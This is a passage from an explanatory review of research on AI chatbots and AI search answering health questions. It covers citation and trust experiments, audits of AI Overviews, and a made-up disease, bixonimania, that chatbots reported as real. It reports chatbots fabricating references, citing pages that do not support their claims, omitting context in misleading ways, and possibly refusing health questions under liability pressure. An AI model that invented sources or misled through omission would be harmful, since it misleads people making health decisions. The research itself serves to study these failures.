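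Another proposal is for social media platforms to label AI-generated health content and withhold it from wide distribution until experts have checked it. The experiments on warnings suggest that labels alone would do little to stop people believing false claims, though labels could still help researchers trace where a claim came from. Expert review would do more, but it would be slow and expensive given how much content AI can produce.

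DeVerna and colleagues also propose that companies treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This could prevent some wrong answers, particularly those based on distorted sources. But it would not by itself solve the main problem in Bean and colleagues' trial, where people left out symptoms or failed to act on a correct suggestion. It could also leave a chatbot with little to offer on questions those sources don't cover.

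Finally, DeVerna and colleagues want US lawmakers to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance, and to remove any protection the chatbots have under Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether that law covers chatbot answers. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI summaries had made about certain publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and found the company responsible for them even though it told users to verify them. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations, not health, but DeVerna and colleagues think its reasoning would also apply to medical answers.

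Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent errors. It could also lead them to refuse health questions or send everyone to a doctor, which would be a loss for people who can't see one. A court would still need a record of the conversation to decide whether the chatbot or the user had made the mistake.

### What people gain from access

Chatbots offer some people help they would struggle to get elsewhere. DeVerna and colleagues note that reliable health information online is often written for clinicians, and that doctors' jargon can leave patients confused or reluctant to ask questions. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis in plain language at any hour, and patients can ask it to repeat the explanation without embarrassment. For people who face language barriers or have no access to care, it may be the only medical advice they can afford. KFF found in 2026 that lower-income adults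 who turn to social media or AI for health information are more likely than others to give cost and lack of access as reasons.

A chatbot can also lead people to seek professional care. In the Chinese vaccine trial, one seems to have prompted parents to ask a health professional about the vaccine.

The control group in Bean and colleagues' trial could search the internet and read the NHS website, so the trial shows only that the LLMs were no better than those alternatives. It does not measure how much a chatbot helps someone with no other source of advice. Someone who can't find or understand a good website might gain more from a chatbot, even an imperfect one.

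However, the people who most need this help may get the worst answers. DeVerna and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which LLMs answered health questions substantially less accurately and less consistently in other languages than in English. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. DeVerna and colleagues also worry that offering chatbots to underserved communities could weaken the incentive to give them human care.

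## Whether citations make readers more careful or more trusting

An answer with sources looks better researched than one without, so readers may trust it more even if they never open the sources. Readers who do open them may discover that the answer is wrong. Experiments have found both effects.

### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The experiment took place on a single day in March 2024. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most.

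Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The researchers, not the model, supplied the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to each answer and attaching the top results. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, they instead attached random pages from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might have cited a page about cooking.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust about as much as five, and both effects were small (Cohen's d of roughly 0.16 and 0.19).

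Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, trust rose by 0.39 points with relevant citations and, by subtraction, by only about 0.13 points with random ones. They did not test whether that smaller gain could be due to chance. They also analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

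*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, people trusted AI search less than ordinary search. Links and citations raised their trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or the AI had invented them.

Showing how confident the AI was in its conclusions had the opposite effect. People were less willing to trust and share the answer, whether that confidence was high or low. Perhaps any mention of confidence reminds people that the system can be wrong.

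People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users in March 2025. Some thought a percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already verified its answer, which would make further checking unnecessary.

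Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to look things up and make plans. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, but they did not feel a need to check the citations.

A relevant source is a fair reason to trust an answer a little more, so greater trust is not always a mistake. Ding and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right. It is harder to defend trusting an answer more because of an irrelevant or invented source, which provides no evidence for it.

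### Why people who check trust less

Ding and colleagues explain their results with an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. On this view, a citation raises trust because it gives people the opportunity to check, whether or not they use it, but actually checking is a sign that trust is low. They add that a citation also looks like an endorsement from somebody else.

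The data fit this prediction. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking meant only hovering over the citation's number, which displayed the cited page's web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

This correlation does not show that checking reduced trust. Participants may have looked at the citation because they already doubted the answer, as Baier's idea would suggest, or the address may have looked irrelevant and caused the doubt. Sceptical people may also have checked more, as with Aida's optional button.

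Another result suggests that participants often had doubts before they looked at a citation. Those who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions, though noticing that it had cited an irrelevant page might have lowered their trust. But some may not have noticed, because it is hard to judge a page from its web address.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Clicking is therefore not necessarily a sign of distrust, since it can also come from curiosity.

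Only randomly assigning people to check can separate these explanations. Liao and Sundar's required verification button did so, but only for false claims.

### An experiment in which sources helped

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that sources made people less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

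For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had actually prepared all the answers in advance with GPT-4o, and half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw one answer of each kind, and nobody learned which were correct until the end, if at all.

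The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave answers without sources, participants agreed more often with the wrong answers than with the right ones, probably because the correct answers were surprising and the wrong ones sounded more plausible. Adding sources raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 points when it was wrong.

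The last row is the closest to AI search, which normally gives an explanation along with its links. The benefit of sources was smaller there. Adding them to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points, almost back to the level for an answer with neither an explanation nor sources.

Sources also made wrong answers seem better justified. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for Theta's wrong answers 2.8 when the answers were given alone and 3.9 when they came with sources. Participants' confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4, even though more than two thirds of those answers still matched Theta's wrong ones. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag".

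These ratings help reconcile the experiment with the other two. Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, measured mainly trust, but Kim and colleagues also measured reliance. Sources can make an answer seem more credible to most readers while leading a minority to find the error and reject it.

### What differed between the experiments

The tasks gave people different reasons to look at a source. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study asked whatever came to mind and only had to say how much they trusted the reply, which they could do without finding out whether it was true. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer on a question they probably couldn't answer themselves, and the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere, so the links were their only outside evidence.

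Payment does not explain the difference, because neither study tied it to care or accuracy. Ding and colleagues paid every participant $2, and Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75. Someone with a worrying symptom has more to lose from a wrong answer than these participants did, and so might check more.

The quality of the sources probably mattered most. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search service, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, many of the citations were random, and the researchers recorded only whether people had displayed the address. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

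Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than current chatbots are on ordinary factual questions. Kim and colleagues chose that rate so they could compare equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With a more accurate chatbot, most checks would only confirm the answer, and people might reasonably stop checking. They would then be more likely to miss the remaining errors.

None of these experiments was mainly about health. Warren and colleagues compared medical questions with questions about gardening and mathematics in an experiment with 5,151 people. Participants saw an answer with sources, with a confidence indicator, or with neither, and rated it before and after learning whether it was correct. Sources and confidence indicators slightly affected the first ratings but not the second. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers with or without these additions.

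It is not very reassuring that the effects disappeared, because people rarely get such feedback on health advice and may act on their first impression.

### How often people open the sources

Sources can expose errors only if people look at them, and most participants in these experiments didn't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on at least one source in about 26% of the tasks that offered any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked at all, while 45 did so every time.

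*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of several chatbots seldom interacted with references. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems such as Qwen whose references were less accurate.

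People check sources much more when somebody is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud on a video call while answering questions with ChatGPT. These participants clicked on sources about 64% of the time, two and a half times the rate in the online experiment. Surveys may also overstate how often people check. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time, which could be true of people who open one link in twenty. They said they do this mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources.

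A chatbot's design may affect how often readers check its citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of the people who saw five citations looked at one or more during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Five citations may have made people more curious, or may have been easier to touch with the mouse by accident. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. They report that a chatbot's persona can influence how often people use source pages, and that its effect on checking depends on health literacy, meaning how well someone can find and understand health information. With so few participants, these findings are more useful for guiding further research than for designing a chatbot.

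Many chatbot answers may give readers no source to check, even when they use phrases such as "research suggests" that can sound like citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025 that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The share with sources was probably higher, because the saved conversations did not always preserve the links that users saw.

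In their next message, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Some asked for a source or asked whether the chatbot was sure. A user who asks the chatbot to confirm its own claim is relying on the same system that may have made the mistake. The records do not show who clicked on a link or looked something up elsewhere, so it is unknown how often people checked independently.

### Explanations and counterarguments

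Readers who don't open a source have to judge the answer by its explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right answers (by 11 points) and wrong ones (by 5 points).

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. The researchers did not assign the inconsistencies at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. A fluent model that contradicts itself less often would also give readers fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

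In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether arguments on both sides would help. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, but had no sources to consult.

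People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. An explanation arguing that the answer was correct raised both figures, to 74% and 58%. People judged answers better when they saw arguments both for and against, accepting 68% of the right ones and only 47% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a more favorable view of explanations. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. It was 44% with the one-sided explanation and 41% with arguments for and against. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than no explanation did, but they increased the number of right answers accepted by even more.

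The advantage of seeing both sides is also uncertain. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a difference of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Among the few judgements where people said they already knew the answer, those who saw both sides did worse than those who saw no explanation (62% correct, compared with 80%), so reading counterarguments may sometimes lead people to abandon what they know.

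Still, this is a fairly direct test of having a model present the best case against its own conclusion, and it deserves a larger trial. A health chatbot could give the reasons for waiting a few days with a symptom alongside the reasons for seeing a doctor now. Companies might be reluctant to offer this because, although the one-sided explanation led participants to accept more wrong answers, they rated it as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided one.

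Another approach is to put the evidence next to each claim, so that readers don't have to leave the page to find it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested such an interface for questions about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44). Their lower trust did not seem to make them edit the model's text much more, possibly because they were short of time and had to learn a new tool.

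### When a citation helps

Citations help most when readers open them. When Theta was wrong, Kim and colleagues' participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24% if sources were available but they didn't click, and 20% if there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap between 37% and 24% may reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources, so reading the sources probably changed some minds.

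People who opened a source still got the wrong answer 63% of the time. To catch an error, they also have to find the relevant passage and understand it. In the think-aloud study, one participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources. Across that study, people who checked sources when ChatGPT was wrong avoided its error seven times and repeated it four times.

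Many health claims are harder to check than the size of a board, because a reader may have to work out whether a trial included people of their age, or whether it measured symptoms or only a blood test. Someone who can't answer such questions might open the right paper and be reassured because it mentions the drug in the claim.

Finally, the source has to reveal the error. A page on an unrelated subject can show a careful reader that a claim has no support, and an accurate, relevant page can also provide the correct answer, as the pages in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually did. But a page that makes the same mistake as the chatbot will seem to confirm it, and searching elsewhere may not help if it leads the reader back to the same source. When Seymour and colleagues' participants did check facts themselves, they often used the same sources as Copilot.

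## AI search answers that cite real pages and still mislead

A citation protects a reader only if the source exists, supports the claim and suits the reader's situation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI health misinformation, treats these as separate conditions and argues that an ordinary list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that. AI search now rarely invents sources, but it is less reliable at citing pages that support its claims. Even a fully supported answer can mislead by leaving something out.

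### Invented references

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 health questions each. Their audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, which *BMJ Open* published in April 2026, rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. About 20% were highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, and they refused to answer only twice.

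The chatbots' references were also poor, with a median completeness score of 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list, partly because some references did not exist.

The audit probably overstates how often chatbots answer ordinary questions badly. The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and chose five fields where it is already common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where good information is presumably easier to find. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The audit also tested old models, which PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and a version of ChatGPT from November 2022.

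Newer chatbots have done better on other questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four on questions about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. No answer contained potentially harmful advice. The questions and criteria differed from those in the *BMJ Open* audit, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

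Whether a chatbot invents references seems to depend largely on whether it searches the web. For *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery in August 2025, with and without a request for references. They counted how many of the 1,249 references were fabricated or irrelevant. Five chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, gave none. The rate was 34% for Grok 3 and 25% for one version of DeepSeek, though each gave fewer than 30 references. Some of the fabrications had plausible titles and web addresses that appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic.

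The four chatbots that gave fabricated or irrelevant references were the same four that gave references only when asked. They probably wrote at least some of those references from memory, while the other five probably cited pages they had just retrieved. Newer models may still fabricate references if they work from memory. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it avoided fabricating any in those answers.

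### Real pages that do not support the claim

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cite real pages, but Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the summaries' claims were unsupported. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 subjects they audited, at 94.8%, but the sample included only 74 health summaries.

Most of the unsupported claims did not contradict the cited pages. Across all subjects, 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the pages the researchers' software could read, and 4.1% conflicted with at least one of them. The software skipped social media and YouTube, so some of the missing claims may have appeared there. On the most generous assumption, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

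An audit of harder health questions found that the cited pages supported much less of what the answers said. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, and many were several sentences long. Google produced an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation and could be checked, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the AI Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

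In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports a third audit, which the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times* using difficult general-knowledge questions. The three audits counted support differently.

| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | What the claims had to match | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 | Trending health searches | Anything on any page the summary cited | 94.8% |
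| Webb, early 2026 | General knowledge | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Detailed health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% |

These figures do not show that AI Overviews got worse during 2026. Oumi's test would count a claim as unsupported even if the evidence was two paragraphs below the linked passage. Harder questions may explain some of the gap between the two health figures, but probably not most of it. In their sample, Agnoli and colleagues found that support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, before they corrected for their software being too strict. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in method, and the true rate for an everyday health search is uncertain.

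An unsupported claim can also be true. In Oumi's audit, 91% of the summaries answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi also compared summaries from Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the same 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that the questions do not resemble real searches and that some of the official answers are wrong. Those objections matter more for the accuracy figures than for the decline in support, since both models answered the same questions.

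Similarly, Agnoli and colleagues found that health summaries with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Summaries that cited nothing scored about the same as those with citations. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the summaries using HealthBench's physician-written lists of what a good answer to each question should and should not include.

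The researchers suggest several explanations. Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or it may write the answer first and find pages to match. The pages may also be out of date. Errors in the automated grading may have hidden a weak relationship. But if the result is right, someone who confirms that a page supports a sentence has learned little about the quality of the whole answer.

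### Accurate sentences, missing context

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI search can mislead people even when it reports its sources accurately. The researchers sent 178 searches to AI Overviews and to Perplexity. The searches covered 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial, such as chronic Lyme disease, adrenal fatigue and wind turbine syndrome, and 28 procedures, including breast biopsies and heart transplants. The researchers had GPT-4o label what each answer mentioned and spot-checked the labels. Perplexity was using a model based on Llama 3.1 at the time, and both services have since moved to newer models.

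| Search | What the answer mentioned | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a disputed diagnosis | That it is disputed | 100% | 100% |
| The symptoms of that diagnosis | That it is disputed | 56% | 69% |
| The complications of a procedure | How often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| The complications of a procedure | The procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

Both services always mentioned that these diagnoses are disputed when the search was just the name, so they evidently had access to that information. When the word "symptoms" was added, they often left it out, even where the cited pages discussed the controversy. The sample is small (Perplexity's 69% is 18 of 26 answers), but the drop from 100% is large.

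The wording of a search also affected which pages the services cited. For each procedure, Wong and colleagues asked why it is safe and why it is dangerous, then compared the two lists of sources using Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = pages on both lists / different pages on the two lists combined

The lists of pages cited in the safe and dangerous answers had an average similarity of 0.16 for Google's AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity, where 0 means no page in common and 1 means identical lists. Similarity is the number of pages that both answers cite, divided by the total number of different pages cited. For example, two answers that cite six pages each and share two of them cite ten different pages, so their similarity is 2/10 = 0.20. If every answer cited six pages, the safe and dangerous answers would share one or two pages on AI Overviews and about three on Perplexity.

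Different questions should have somewhat different sources, and Wong and colleagues do not report how much the lists differ between two neutral wordings, so the low scores are weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence is that the answers differed even when they cited the same page. One search service used a British health service page about the early risks of kidney transplants for both questions, but drew different facts from it, both of which someone deciding about a transplant would want to know. The "dangerous" answer reported blood clots and nerve damage, which affects up to 5% of patients. The "safe" answer reported a very low risk of getting cancer from a donated kidney.

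Wong and colleagues use pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words, to explain why such answers mislead. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is trying to help and will mention anything important. If someone holding a prescription asks for the nearest pharmacy and hears there is one round the corner, they will assume it is open. If the speaker knows it is closed, the answer is true but misleading.

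Someone who asks for the symptoms of chronic Lyme disease and gets a list will probably assume that doctors accept the diagnosis, because a knowledgeable person would have mentioned it if they didn't. A list of complications that doesn't say how common each one is can make rare problems seem likely.

The most serious example concerns double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts. When the researchers looked up whether to have one for cancer, the answer said that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The cited page did say this, but it also said that the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery does, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. Without that information, a reader could easily conclude that this irreversible operation is the safer choice.

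The sentence here would pass a check of whether the cited page supports it. But unlike the company's web page in the invented lozenge example, this page also contains the information that corrects the mistake. Someone who opened it and read past the matching sentence could find the correction. The answer gives them little reason to do so, however, and readers seldom open sources anyway.

AI search can also remove context by repeating a technical term without explaining it. One answer in Wong and colleagues' collection described a "significant increase" in undiagnosed diabetes. The rate in the source had risen from 10.3% to 11.6%, which was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) but not large. Another question was whether antibiotics cause colon cancer. The answer began with "yes" and stated that they can slightly increase the risk, but the studies had found only that antibiotic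 use and colon cancer tend to occur together, which does not show that antibiotics are the cause.

### How serious the omissions are

Wong and colleagues did not test whether readers drew the wrong conclusions. The argument from pragmatics makes it likely that they would, but people who search for complications may already know why they need the operation. The researchers also chose their searches to reveal the problem, and probably few people ask why a hysterectomy is safe.

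Any short answer has to leave out some context, whether or not generative AI wrote it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. They found medical safeguards in only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets, the short answers that Google takes from a web page. An AI Overview may still mislead more than a snippet if readers take it for a balanced summary of many sources.

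The audit by Agnoli and colleagues suggests that omissions were still the main weakness of AI Overviews in September 2026, although it did not repeat Wong and colleagues' searches. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covered details such as important steps, caveats and warning symptoms. Even for accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and false statements for 11%.

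The completeness score is probably too harsh. The physicians wrote their lists for chatbot answers somewhat longer than AI Overviews. The Overviews averaged 283 words, and longer ones tended to score slightly better. A short answer that leaves out a minor caveat may still serve the reader well. In emergencies, where an omission could be fatal, the Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

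For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made such a claim. One of the claims to avoid was advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. A general check for factual errors missed many of these claims, since 93.4% of the summaries it covered passed.

### Normal ranges for liver tests

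In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews had given misleading answers to health searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to ARY News' *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (2026), the summary gave numbers without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. People with abnormal results could therefore have thought they were healthy.

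A normal range describes the results of most healthy people in a particular group. For some liver tests, the range differs between men and women, so the same result can be normal for one person and abnormal for another. The figures in the summary may well have matched a cited page, but the reader needed to know whom they applied to.

The same investigation found plainer errors. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists called the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). A reader could catch that mistake by checking a good medical page, but could not catch the problem with the liver figures by checking a page that listed the same numbers.

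Google removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the *Guardian* it does not comment on individual removals and concentrates on broad improvements. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the same searches could still produce a summary. Removing summaries one search at a time can deal with the cases a newspaper finds, but people can ask about a liver test in hundreds of ways.

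### Possible remedies

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to broaden its response and stop producing summaries for questions that are too complex or risky. Their results give mixed support for using risk as the criterion, because summaries for high-risk questions scored better than those for low-risk ones. This was mainly because the summaries were good at recognising emergencies, but they still scored better when the researchers left emergency recognition out. The researchers also did not grade the ordinary search results against the physicians' lists, so it is unclear whether people would learn more from the links alone. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the control group, who mostly used search engines and familiar websites, did no worse than people with an LLM, but that trial did not test AI Overviews.

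Another suggestion, from Agnoli and colleagues, is that Google favour academic and government sites. AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results for the same question, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. Favouring other sites could help where a source has something to sell, but the researchers found only small differences in quality between the pages AI Overviews cited and the ordinary results. Source quality was also almost unrelated to how well the summaries scored, with correlations of 0.10 on one quality scale and −0.05 on another. In the mastectomy example, the source was sound but the answer drawn from it was misleading.

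Software could also check each claim before the reader sees it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system intended to trace each claim in a medical answer to its source and correct it if necessary. Such a system should help with unsupported citations like the one about keeping a child awake. It would do little about omissions, so the sentence about why patients choose a double mastectomy would still pass.

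Wong and colleagues propose that AI search should consider why someone is asking. A person who looks up the complications of a hysterectomy may be deciding whether to have one, so the answer should also include how common the complications are and what the operation achieves. The system would also consider each source's main point and what a reader is likely to conclude from the summary. They outline how researchers might build such a system using mathematical models of human communication, but they did not build or test one.

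They also discuss the objection that people should get what they ask for, since guessing at someone's motives can be patronising and extra information makes an answer harder to use. They reply that people tend to search in ways that confirm what they already believe, and that even good health literacy does not fully prevent this. Their reply is a convincing reason to add one sentence, such as a note that most doctors do not accept a particular diagnosis. It is a less convincing reason to let a system reshape the whole answer around a guess about the person, because the guess may be wrong.

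A more modest approach would be to require specific context in answers to common types of health question, such as how often a complication occurs or whom a normal range applies to. This would not cover every case, but companies could do it without knowing anything about the user, and outsiders could check whether they had done so.

Agnoli and colleagues also recommend teaching people to check AI answers against the sources. To find an omission, though, people have to read beyond the sentence that matches the answer. Searching again with the opposite wording may also help, since asking why an operation is safe brought up different facts from asking why it is dangerous. Checking this way takes time and some idea of what might be missing, and people reading about an unfamiliar diagnosis often don't know what to look for.

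Wong and colleagues have published their searches, so anyone can test whether a newer AI Overview mentions the dispute over chronic Lyme disease when a user asks only about the symptoms.

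## An invented disease that chatbots reported as real

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They put a few texts about it online to see whether LLMs would repeat them. Within weeks, several chatbots described the condition as real, and an article in a medical journal did the same later that year. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026.

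The chatbots seem to have reported their sources fairly accurately, but the sources were fiction. This is the reverse of the problem in the double mastectomy example.

### From a blog to a medical journal

The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students, most of them in health fields, how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers.

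The team began with two posts on the blogging site Medium, the earlier dated 16 March 2024. According to *Nature*, on 13 April Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini told users that too much blue light caused it.

Two preprints (research papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them) followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on Preprints.org on 26 April. It described software that could supposedly recognise the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy, and estimated that about 1 in 90,000 people had it. Perplexity repeated that estimate the next day. The same month, ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had bixonimania, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The other preprint, *Bixonimania*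 (2024), appeared on 6 May and described a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light increased the pigmentation around people's eyes by 15%.

The team filled both papers with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and the university behind the research does not exist. The April paper contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and the May paper describes its participants as "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". In the April paper, the authors also thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

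Other signs took some knowledge to spot. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to the sun, runs from I to VI, but the May paper reports results for skin types Q and Z. The two groups in that paper also differed greatly in eyelid colour before the trial began, which random assignment should have made very unlikely.

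Preprints.org received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on 15 April and approved it ten days later, so any checks it made missed the paper's jokes.

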